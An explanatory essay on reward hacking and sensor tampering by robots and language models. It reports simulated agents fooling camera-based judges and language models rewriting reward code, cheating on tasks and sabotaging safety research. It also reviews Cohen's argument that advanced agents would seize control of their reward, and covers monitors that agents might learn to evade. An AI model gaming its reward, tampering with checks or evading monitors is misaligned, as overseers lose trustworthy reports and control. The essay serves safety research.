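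Reward hacking can return if approval depends on what actually happens after an action. In another of the paper's tasks, the researchers based approval on letting a fixed model finish the job and scoring the result, and the agent learned to exploit that model. A supervisor at the bench who waited for the camera-based score before rating each movement would make a similar mistake, because a false image would earn approval for the movements that produced it. A better forecaster doesn't necessarily help, because someone asked to predict the camera-based score may correctly predict that covering the lens will produce a 1.

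## Have robots fooled the cameras that judge their work?

Simulated robots have earned reward for tasks they had not done, both from people watching through a camera and from models that score camera images. In 2026, a physical robot arm repeated a mistake that one of these models had rewarded in simulation. Nobody appears to have published a case of a physical robot learning to alter the camera itself.

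A robot can get a false reward from a camera image without covering or damaging the lens or otherwise changing the sensor. In *viewpoint exploitation*, the camera works normally, but the robot keeps what matters out of view. In *exploitation of perception errors*, the image shows what matters, but the model that scores the image misreads it.

### The grasping illusion

The best-known case is the agent, mentioned earlier, that only appeared to grasp an object because its hand was between the object and the camera. It comes from a project on learning rewards from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict the answers. If r̂ is the reward that the network gives at each step, the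 predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)).

If two clips have total estimated rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 0.73. Training adjusts the estimated reward, r̂, until these probabilities fit people's choices, while the agent learns to collect as much r̂ as it can. The reward therefore depends on what people can see in the clips.

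The robot was simulated, according to OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People saw the scene from a single viewpoint, as Dharna and colleagues point out, and had trouble judging depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue, which fixed this particular problem.

The evidence for this much-repeated case is a short paragraph and an animation. The post doesn't say how the researchers noticed the illusion or how often it occurred, and the main text of the paper doesn't mention it.

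More feedback of the same kind would probably not have helped. The method collects human judgments on clips where several copies of the reward network disagree. If people consistently mistake the illusion for a grasp, the copies will learn to agree about it.

Continued feedback helps when people can recognise the bad behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Anyone watching can see that problem, but the grasping robot's raters needed a better view.

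### The flipped brick

In another case from the same year, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). A better view would have made no difference, because the simulator supplied the exact positions of both bricks. An arm moving at random would almost never stack them, so the researchers added smaller rewards for steps along the way, including 0.25 for a grasp.

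Popov and colleagues used the brick's height to detect a grasp, reasoning that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the reward measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

The position data were correct, so this is reward gaming. Popov and colleagues list it among several surprises they encountered while designing the reward. In another, the agent held the brick but never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before getting the stacking reward.

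They don't say how they repaired the flipping reward, but they found a way to do without it. When they started some attempts partway through a successful run, the arm learned to stack while being rewarded only for the finished stack, which leaves fewer conditions for a programmer to get wrong.

### Models as judges

A robot working from camera images usually has no exact positions to check, and paying people to watch every attempt is expensive, so researchers train models to judge success. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the cheaper and more frequent a judgement is, the weaker a high score is as evidence about the task.

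They also explain why a judge that is accurate on average can still make a bad reward. When engineers use the judge to rank attempts a robot has already made, its errors tend to average out. But training searches for whatever scores highly, so one rare kind of failure with a high score may be enough to spoil the reward.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can reach situations unlike any in a success classifier's training data, which the classifier wrongly labels as successes. At the factory bench, a classifier trained only on empty slots and properly seated parts might give a 1 to a part lying on its side. The paper's remedy is to ask the user about a modest number of the situations the robot reaches. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes another remedy, which is to add every state the policy visits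 to the classifier's training data as a failure and update the classifier after each round.

Many newer systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text, to check whether the robot has followed an instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained with such a model on a nut-assembly task collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the task, because the model often marked attempts as successful too early. The researchers could see this because the environment also supplied the true reward, and they used demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

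Models make similar mistakes with physical robots. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. It gave another robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer. Some of the model's errors occurred during reinforcement learning, where they could reinforce the wrong behaviour, but the errors alone don't show that a robot had learned to seek them out. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrasing an instruction can also change the reward for the same movements.

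A flawed judge can do harm even when the robot isn't learning from its scores. Some robots generate several candidate actions, score them with a model and carry out the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that adding candidates can make the robot do worse, because each one is another chance for a bad action to get a high score by mistake. When the scores were noisy, success at handing over a soda fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The paper highlights tasks with a strong effect, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

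One simple precaution is to require more confidence from the judge. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model overestimated success when asked for a yes or no. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes on 40 hand-labelled attempts. But a stricter threshold helps only if real successes score higher than convincing failures.

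### The wrong drawer

A policy can learn to produce convincing failures that score almost as high as successes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a published model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. The researchers measured the actual outcome from the simulator's internal state.

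Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's own measure of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect as Robometer.

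An engineer could easily miss this, because success was rising and Robometer looked accurate. If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer one, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. These failures made up about 17% of all failures, and the rest were easy to recognise:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

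Luo and colleagues also explain why training made both outcomes more common. Let p(c) be the probability of an outcome c, and let β measure how strongly training holds the policy to its starting behaviour. When that hold is strong, so that 1/β is close to zero,

d ln p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r].

The right-hand side is the outcome's average reward minus the average over all attempts. The overall average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so training favoured the two outcomes almost equally. Wrong-drawer failures could be favoured without outscoring successes because they outscored the many attempts in which the arm achieved nothing.

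The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. The original policy had opened the wrong drawer in 10 of 120 attempts. Policies trained with Robometer did so in 29 of 120, and those trained on the simulator's measure did so in 12 of 120. The gap between the two kinds of training was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Robometer also misjudged the original policy's videos from the physical arm, giving wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

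The camera clearly showed which drawer was open. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher ratings to attempts that opened the middle one. It detected that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the right one, so this is a case of exploiting a perception error.

The repair uses the simulator to remove the misleading evidence. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, re-renders the images and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks like one in which nothing moved. On the physical arm, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 attempts and succeeded about as often as the other Robometer policies. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful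 attempts often nudged the other drawers.

For physical workshops, which have no simulator state to reset, Luo and colleagues suggest having people label one batch of the initial policy's attempts before training. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This check was correct in all nine of their studies, including a block-stacking task in which wrong-object failures rose from 20% to 69%. However, it works only for kinds of failure that people think to look for and that the initial policy already produces.

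### Rewarding videos of robots

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, studied reward hacking without using a robot. They trained a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change, to generate videos of a robot doing a task. The model received a reward for each finished video.

Some of the videos resembled the grasping illusion, with blur, shadows or an obstruction hiding a physical defect. Others showed hardly any movement, simplified the background or broke the laws of physics. Two standard reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, each gave a positive reward to all 60 test clips in which the task had failed or its result was impossible to see.

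They built a more careful judge, which first describes a video without knowing the task and then compares the description with a fixed list of requirements. It gave a positive reward to none of the 60 clips when built on one multimodal model, and to three when built on another. Most of the improvement came from a rule that gives no reward if the task has failed or if something essential is out of sight. Without the rule, the score is

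(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P),

where T stands for task completion, P for physical plausibility and V for visual quality. A clear, plausible video of a complete failure has T = 0 and P = V = 1, so it would still earn 0.3. Removing the rule brought the number of wrongly rewarded clips back up to 48 and 51.

These results are weaker than they look. Another model labelled the clips, and the researchers had revised their judge through 16 versions using the same videos. Training with the two standard reward models changed the rewards only slightly, so the study gives stronger evidence that those reward models have blind spots than that training pushed the video generator towards them.

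### Has a physical robot changed its own sensor?

None of these learners altered a sensor:

| Case | Robot | Source of the reward | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping illusion | Simulated | People's comparisons of video clips | Viewpoint exploitation |
| Flipped brick | Simulated | Program with exact positions | Reward gaming |
| Wrong drawer | Trained in simulation, tested on a physical arm | Model scoring images | Exploitation of perception errors |
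| Generated videos | None | Models scoring video | Hidden views and perception errors |

Agents in simulated worlds have changed their own observations, as with the bucket in the tomato garden. But searches of arXiv, the main repository for AI research papers, found no public case of a physical robot learning to tamper with its observations for reward. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web, and a company might not publish such an incident.

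The nearest case on physical hardware is an experiment by Bird and Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues retell. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The best design scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was unstable. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these happened to be steady during the two milliseconds when the scoring program sampled them. The measuring equipment worked normally, so this was gaming too, though it relied on a physical effect the researchers hadn't considered.

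The lack of a robot case is only weak evidence that robots wouldn't do this, because few of these experiments gave a physical robot the chance. The policies in the drawer study, for example, had finished learning before anyone put them on the arm.

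## When could a capable embodied agent learn to corrupt its sensors?

A capable embodied agent could learn to corrupt a sensor if it can change the sensor's readings, its reward depends on those readings, it discovers that changing them can increase its reward, and it gains more from a false reading than it loses. Training must also reinforce the early steps of tampering and take place in an environment where tampering would work. Simulations support most of these conditions, but there is very little evidence from physical robots.

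### Six conditions

| Condition | Main support |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions can alter the reading | Simulated agents, and outside attackers on physical sensors |
| Reward depends on the reading | Experiments that gave some agents a protected reward |
| The agent discovers the effect | Simulations of discovery by trial; mostly argument for inference from prior knowledge |
| Training credits the early steps | Small simulated worlds |
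| The gain exceeds the cost | Proofs about idealised agents, and a few simulations |
| Learning happens where tampering is possible | Mostly argument |

The evidence is clearest for the second condition, because researchers can remove the link between reading and reward without changing anything else. In Unlock Door, protecting the reward channel removed this link, and tampering fell to the level of accidental knocks. Africa and Ting made a similar comparison with language models. In both versions of their experiment, a model answered a question and then graded itself in response to the same prompt, but only one version used the grade as the reward. On the summarising task, the average grade exceeded the model's accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence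 that the model showed without it.

Inflation was much lower, about 0.20, when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive and the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed high grade is more tempting when the task is ambiguous and the reward for honest work is uncertain. If so, a robot whose task is hard to judge would have more reason to tamper than one whose successes are obvious. This is a guess about results from three tasks and two small models, but it agrees with the delusion box argument, in which a less successful agent needs less confidence before it gambles on a false reading.

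An agent can discover by accident that corrupting its sensors can increase its reward. The tomato-watering agents only had to step on the bucket square while exploring, and a robot that works in front of a camera will sometimes block the view. Inferring this beforehand is harder, because the agent needs to know how its movements change the image and how the image changes its reward.

Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model can be extracted from the agent's policy, and it must become more accurate as the agent performs better or takes on more complex goals. This makes it more plausible that a capable robot could infer how corrupting its sensors would affect its reward. But a robot that excels at fitting parts might have a very good model of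 metal and friction and no model of the program that grades its images. In the simulated tests, the agents either found the effect by chance or planned with a model that already contained it.

Camera Dropbox provides most of the evidence for the fourth condition, because lengthening the horizon was enough to make the agent switch from honest behaviour to blocking. For the fifth, Metoyer showed that even a modest penalty on the reset button can deter a trained agent from tampering.

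Meeting all six conditions doesn't guarantee that an agent will tamper. Metoyer's agents could reach a button that gave them reward, yet most learned neither to press it constantly nor to do the task. Greater capability doesn't make the conditions unnecessary, either. Everitt and colleagues describe designs in which even an arbitrarily capable agent would not have tampering as an instrumental goal.

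### How an agent differs from an outside attacker

Security researchers have shown that many sensors can give false readings, but a learning agent's situation differs from that of people who attack sensors.

| | Outside attacker | Embodied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to reach the sensor, often from a distance | Carries the sensor or works in front of it |
| Knowledge | Can study an identical device, but may not see the target's readings | Receives many of its own readings, but may not know how the sensor works |
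| Equipment | Can bring transmitters, lights or loudspeakers | Has its body and whatever is within reach |
| Trials | Usually few against the real target | Thousands or millions during training |
| Motive | Chooses an effect, often a harmful one | Does whatever training has rewarded |

A robot that steers by lidar receives its own lidar data, while someone attacking a vehicle may be unable to see the vehicle's data. The robot also receives a reward after each attempt to corrupt its sensors, which it can use to measure how well the attempt worked, while an attacker may have to judge success from outside.

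An agent could learn to corrupt a sensor through repeated trials without understanding how the sensor works. Son and colleagues started from the known physics of gyroscopes and tested which ones could be disturbed by sound. A learning algorithm doesn't need this knowledge, because it reinforces whatever actions happened to precede a high reward. But it can only reinforce actions the agent has already taken, and trials on a physical robot are slow. The agents in Unlock Door trained for far more steps than most robots could take in a workshop.

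Some attacks on sensors are irrelevant here because an attacker and an agent have different motives. An attacker may want to disable a sensor that isn't used to compute any reward, such as the gyroscope that keeps a drone level. Training gives an agent no reason to do this, and a robot that depends on the gyroscope has a good reason to leave it alone.

### Ordinary movement and special hardware

A robot can use ordinary movement to block a camera's view, turn the camera away or put one object in front of another. The hand in the grasping illusion and the box in Camera Dropbox both worked this way. Movement can also blur an image or disturb a sensor through vibration. Opryshko and colleagues' simulated runners earned their bonus by moving in a way that made a modelled sensor fail, although the researchers had built that failure into the simulation.

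Other faults require equipment that a robot arm doesn't have. False satellite signals require a radio transmitter, and most false lidar and radar returns require a device that emits light or radio waves. The best-known attacks on gyroscopes and accelerometers used a separate sound source. These attacks show that the sensors are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that a robot could produce the same faults with its own body.

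Some machines already carry hardware that could corrupt their sensors, installed for another purpose. The clearest case is the phone whose music controlled the readings of its own accelerometer, and many robots have loudspeakers, lamps or radios. The risk depends on what the policy controls. A policy whose actions are joint movements cannot use a loudspeaker, even one on the robot's chest. A policy that can also run programs or operate devices has many more ways to affect its sensors, and its designers are less likely to have listed them all.

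Motion sensors also make it harder to distinguish tampering from gaming. A robot that shakes itself really accelerates, and its accelerometer measures this correctly. If the robot earns reward for walking and the program counts shakes as steps, the error is in the reward function, because the sensor reading is accurate.

### Would an advanced agent test where its reward comes from?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its own reward even if nobody had ever rewarded it for doing so. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions for the agent whose camera reads its reward from a display. Cohen distinguishes two hypotheses about the reward: the *distal* model, in which it is the number on the display, and the *proximal* model, in which it is the number the camera picks up.

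The first assumption is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person does. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game 50 times and then moves to another. To do well, it has to work out quickly what earns points in each game. Cohen accepts that a policy could probably do some narrow tasks without such reasoning, and fitting the same part into the same slot all day may be one of them.

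Next, the agent has to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth paying for. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability p. An experiment that would settle the question costs c in lost reward, and if the proximal model is true, acting on it would gain g at each of the N remaining steps. The experiment is worthwhile if

p·g·N > c.

Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If each reward is at most 1, the experiment can raise the agent's expected total reward by only about five billionths, so it isn't worth running. With p = 0.1, g = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the expected gain is 20, and the agent should run almost any experiment that sacrifices little reward.

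Cohen doesn't think that every advanced agent must plan like this, having designed one that doesn't. The design is a *pessimistic* agent, which keeps a set M of models that fit its past observations reasonably well and judges each course of action by the worst of them:

maxₐ min_{m∈M} E_m[reward | a].

If the set of models M is large enough, it will contain one in which an untried action turns out badly, so the agent avoids radically new behaviour. A robot that had never covered its lens would have a reason not to try it. The same caution might keep the robot from finding a better way to do its work.

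The third assumption is that the agent doesn't begin with an overwhelming preference for the distal model. As long as nothing has come between the display and the camera, the two models predict the same rewards, so past data cannot change their relative probability:

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal).

The result then depends on how plausible each model seemed at the start. Cohen expects the assumption to fail for a program that plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than a computer on Earth that simulates a chessboard and could be made to record a false win. The second idea adds little complexity for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, so the assumption is more plausible for a versatile robot than for most game-playing programs.

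One of the interviewers asks whether people could correct the agent by showing it false readings and telling it that those readings don't count. Cohen replies that the agent would learn this through another signal, such as a button press. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera picks up, except when someone presses the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits every observation. Enough of these complications might make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate the idea.

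The fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little by experimenting. This tends to fail for an agent with a short horizon, because an experiment uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. But Cohen warns that a time limit can depend on a physical device too. If an agent cares only about the next hour and could stop the clock that ends the hour, its designers need to ask how long stopping the clock would take.

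If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the experiment and finds that its reward follows the camera and not the display. The remaining two assumptions are that the agent's possible actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it. Cohen concludes that such an agent would try to take over the world, because anything less would leave a chance that someone might interrupt its reward.

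Physical restrictions could make the fifth assumption false. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in an enclosure with the person who rewards it, limiting its actions to text on a screen, and having it maximize only the rewards that arrive before the person leaves. The agent might still deceive that person, but it would gain nothing from events outside. This would not help at a factory bench, where the robot has to move things to be useful.

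Cohen's argument also has little bearing on small acts of tampering. An agent with a long horizon should regard merely fooling its camera as a poor plan, because it would risk being switched off. When an interviewer asks whether less advanced agents might cause smaller versions of the problem, Cohen doubts that the argument would still work. Yet the simulated agents that did tamper were much simpler than anything Cohen has in mind. They didn't have to account for being switched off, because nobody intervened during their training. Tampering may therefore be most likely in agents too simple to expect intervention and in agents powerful enough to prevent it. An agent between these extremes would have some reason to avoid tampering that people could see.

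### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

The Hear This Idea interviewers raised with Cohen an objection from Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*. To explain it, they compared two ways of getting dogs to perform. One trainer gives treats, and the dogs come to want treats. Another breeds from the best performer in each litter, and those dogs may perform just as well without ever having learned that there was anything to win.

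Turner argues that reward acts on a policy from outside, by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If the bench robot was tracking the part and the slot when it received a 1, training makes it more likely to track parts and slots. Training strengthens a plan to obtain reward only if such a plan was already guiding the robot. A robot that later worked out how its camera affected its reward might therefore not be motivated to exploit this, just as people can turn down a drug they expect to enjoy. It might even avoid the false reward if it predicted that the reward would train it to stop seating parts.

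This is a serious objection to treating every trained robot as a reward maximiser. It mainly concerns algorithms such as policy gradient, which adjust a policy directly and don't search through a model of the world. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition chooses actions for their expected reward. The objection also doesn't rule out a robot learning to tamper by accident. If a robot happens to block its camera while exploring and receives a reward of 1, training will make blocking more likely, whatever the robot was pursuing at the time.

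Cohen replies with an argument that avoids the word "reward". An agent that keeps encountering new video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. The agent can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls that observation a reward. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could, without trying to, collect far more reward than any person could. Cohen thinks that someone who says a chess program "just wants to win" is describing an agent already certain of the distal model, and that such certainty needs an explanation.

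The two sides also disagree about what to conclude from evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making this their main aim. Turner's side takes this as proof that selecting for something need not produce a mind that pursues it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only select for behavior in situations that have occurred. It has had little time to adapt anyone to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could train a policy on imagined situations, including ones no agent has met.

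Another reply is that many capable systems do search for actions with high predicted reward, and the objection was never meant to cover such planners. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this reply some support, because it implies that a general enough agent will have learned a model of the world even if it was trained without an explicit one. But an agent can have such a model without using it to search for reward, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute.

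Under both accounts, a robot that learns by trial and error from a camera-based reward will tamper if training has rewarded tampering. They differ about a robot that has never tampered but comes to understand that it could. Cohen would expect a sufficiently advanced one to try, whereas Turner would expect it to keep pursuing whatever its training had taught it to care about.

### What language models do when they can cheat

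Language models provide the best evidence about agents that start with extensive knowledge of the world. In an early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, the first of which could be exploited through flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Tampering was rare, but the result showed that exploiting loopholes could extend to tampering that training had never rewarded.

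In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This supports part of Turner's picture, since the same reward had different effects depending on how the model interpreted its behaviour. It also shows that a model can use knowledge of cheating that it gained only from reading.

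More recent tests measure how often finished models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. Another language model reviewed the record of each attempt. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging because it suggests that greater capability need not bring more cheating. But the result may be partly a product of the tests, since Africa and Ting point to evidence that frontier models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

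### How far software results carry over to bodies

Cheating is easier for a software agent than for a robot. A software agent can often change a file exactly and in one step, and it has probably been trained on a lot of text about how test programs work. A robot has to use movements that may fail, and there is much less text about how a particular camera at a particular bench affects a reward. The drawbacks of tampering that count in the fifth condition are therefore usually greater for a robot.

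The software results apply best to robots when they concern what a model knows and what its training has encouraged. Developers increasingly build robot policies on language models, and if a model has learned to satisfy a checker instead of a user, there is no obvious reason the habit would be limited to text. The cheating rates do not apply to robots, because each was measured on a particular set of software tasks, and a robot might have opportunities to tamper far more or far less often.

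### Training in simulation and then freezing the policy

Many robots learn in a simulator and then work with a fixed policy. They don't meet the sixth condition, because they no longer learn in the place where their real sensors are. If such a robot blocks a camera at the bench, no reward reinforces the movement. Learning only in a simulator also removes much of the danger from faults that the simulator doesn't contain. A simulator that draws camera images from the shapes in a scene will show a blocked view without extra programming, but sound will disturb a simulated gyroscope only if someone has programmed that effect.

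The robot keeps what it learned before its policy was frozen. If the simulator calculates reward from its own exact record of the scene, a false image earns no reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to produce one. If the reward comes from simulated images, the policy can learn to fool the system that judges them and continue doing so in the workshop, as the wrong-drawer policies did with a perception error.

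A frozen policy also cannot find out which of two goals its designers intended. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a game character that earns reward for reaching a star, which is always on the right during training. If the star then moves to the left, an agent that still receives reward can try both directions and correct itself, but one that no longer receives reward may keep going right. A robot trained to make an image show a seated part is in a similar position if the image was always accurate in the simulator. At the bench, it might keep seating parts, or it might use any method that produces the right image.

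Cohen expects agents that can't observe reward after deployment to be of limited use for some tasks, which gives developers a reason to let robots keep learning. Developers can do this without updating the policy while the robot works, by collecting its attempts, keeping those that the camera scored as successes and training the next version on them. Tampering may still be possible during this work, and a false success can shape the next version much as a false reward would.

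Freezing does even less to stop a model that reasons before it acts, because the model may work out during a single task, without being taught by reward, that a check is easy to satisfy. AISI found examples of models cheating without being prompted to. A robot controlled by a reasoning model could meet the third condition in the same way, although nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with physical sensors.

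## How far can redundant sensors expose a false reading?

Redundant sensors can expose a false reading if at least one working sensor would contradict it. Finding the true value usually requires a majority of the sensors to be working. Control engineers proved these results for machines under attack from outside. Some of their assumptions are harder to justify when the error comes from the robot's own controller, the program that moves its joints.

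### Predicting what a sensor should read

Even a single sensor offers some redundancy, because a robot's movements follow physical laws. If a gripper is 100 mm from the slot and the motors move it 20 mm closer, a distance sensor should read about 80 mm. The *residual* is the difference between the actual reading and this prediction. Many monitors make the prediction with a *Kalman filter*, a program that combines a model of the motion with earlier readings and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

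Accurate sensors vary a little too, so the monitor has to decide how large a residual is suspicious. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses the standard test for a single measurement. If r is the residual and S is the variance of residuals in normal operation, the monitor raises an alarm when

r²/S > τ.

Dividing by S gives a 3 mm error more weight on a precise sensor than on a noisy one. For several sensors, the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) gives the rule as rᵀΣ⁻¹r ≥ τ, where Σ also accounts for how the sensors' errors vary together.

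The choice of threshold, τ, trades false alarms against missed tampering. Suppose that the residuals normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and that the monitor checks one reading a second:

| Threshold τ | False alarms per hour | Chance of missing a 3 mm shift | Chance of missing a 1 mm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 180 | 15% | 83% |
| 6.63 | 36 | 34% | 94% |
| 10.83 | 4 | 61% | 99% |

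No threshold in the table gives both few false alarms and few misses. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) shows that lowering the threshold also limits how much harm an undetected attack can do. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, lowering the threshold to 75% of the level that guarantees no false alarms often caused few of them. That result depended on a specially designed predictor, which gave fewer false alarms than a Kalman filter.

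A monitor can catch smaller shifts by adding up residuals over time. One such method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total:

total ← max(0, total + r − b).

Ordinary errors average zero, so with b set at 0.5 mm the total keeps falling back towards zero. A steady 1 mm shift adds about 0.5 mm per check, so the total reaches 5 mm after roughly 10 checks. This works only if the prediction stays accurate. If a filter uses the false readings to update its prediction, the prediction may gradually move towards them.

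The monitor at the factory bench can read the robot's commands directly from the motors, which gives it one advantage over a monitor facing an outside attacker. But it also needs a model of how each command should affect each sensor. When the arm puts a picture in front of the camera lens, the joints move exactly as commanded, so their residuals stay small. The camera's residual grows only if the monitor has its own prediction of what the image should show.

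If that prediction comes from a model trained on robot experience that includes tampering, the model will learn to predict the false image. A residual measures how far a reading is from the prediction, so it will stay small for a robot that covers its lens on every attempt. The detector for robot teams partly addresses this by also flagging a robot whose measured progress stays near zero, even if the residual is small.

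Engineers could withhold the reward whenever the alarm sounds. At the lowest threshold in the table, false alarms would cancel the reward for one success in 20, so a robot that seats 90% of its parts would earn a reward on about 86% of honest attempts. A false reading that is off by 3 mm would earn a reward 15% of the time, so this robot would do far better by working honestly. But a robot that seats only 10% of its parts would earn a reward on 9.5% of honest attempts and would still do better by tampering. An agent trained against the alarm may also learn to evade it, as one did in the REALab experiments.

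### Five sensors and one position

A residual can show that something is wrong without showing which sensor is at fault. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a monitor can recover the truth anyway. They describe a machine by two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t)
y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The sensor readings are y, and C describes how they depend on the state. The last term, e, is the corruption, which is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one.

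Fawzi and colleagues prove that a monitor can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2s sensors. To see why, suppose two states would give different readings on only 2s sensors, and half of those sensors match one state and half match the other. Either half could be corrupted, so the monitor cannot tell which state is the true one.

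Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the condition more intuitively, as the requirement that the state can still be determined after any 2s sensors are removed. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a recent review, still presents this as the basic condition.

Suppose that five sensors all measure the gripper's distance from the slot, without noise. Any four could go and the fifth would still give the distance, so 2s can be as large as 4 and the monitor can correct two corruptions. It can detect up to four, because a single sound sensor is enough to cause a disagreement. In this example the true distance is 80 mm:

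| Corrupted sensors | Readings (mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80, 80, 80, 95, 95 | The majority is right |
| 3 | 80, 80, 95, 95, 95 | The sensors disagree, but the majority is wrong |
| 4 | 80, 95, 95, 95, 95 | The sensors disagree, but the majority is wrong |
| 5 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | The sensors agree on a false value |

If the state can still be determined after losing any θ sensors, a monitor can detect corruption of up to θ sensors and correct it for fewer than (θ + 1)/2. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that the same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes, which protect digital messages.

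A reward program that corrects false readings by following the majority fails once three of the five sensors are false. One that withholds reward whenever it detects a disagreement fails only when all five are false. The second program is safer, but it also withholds reward whenever one sensor breaks.

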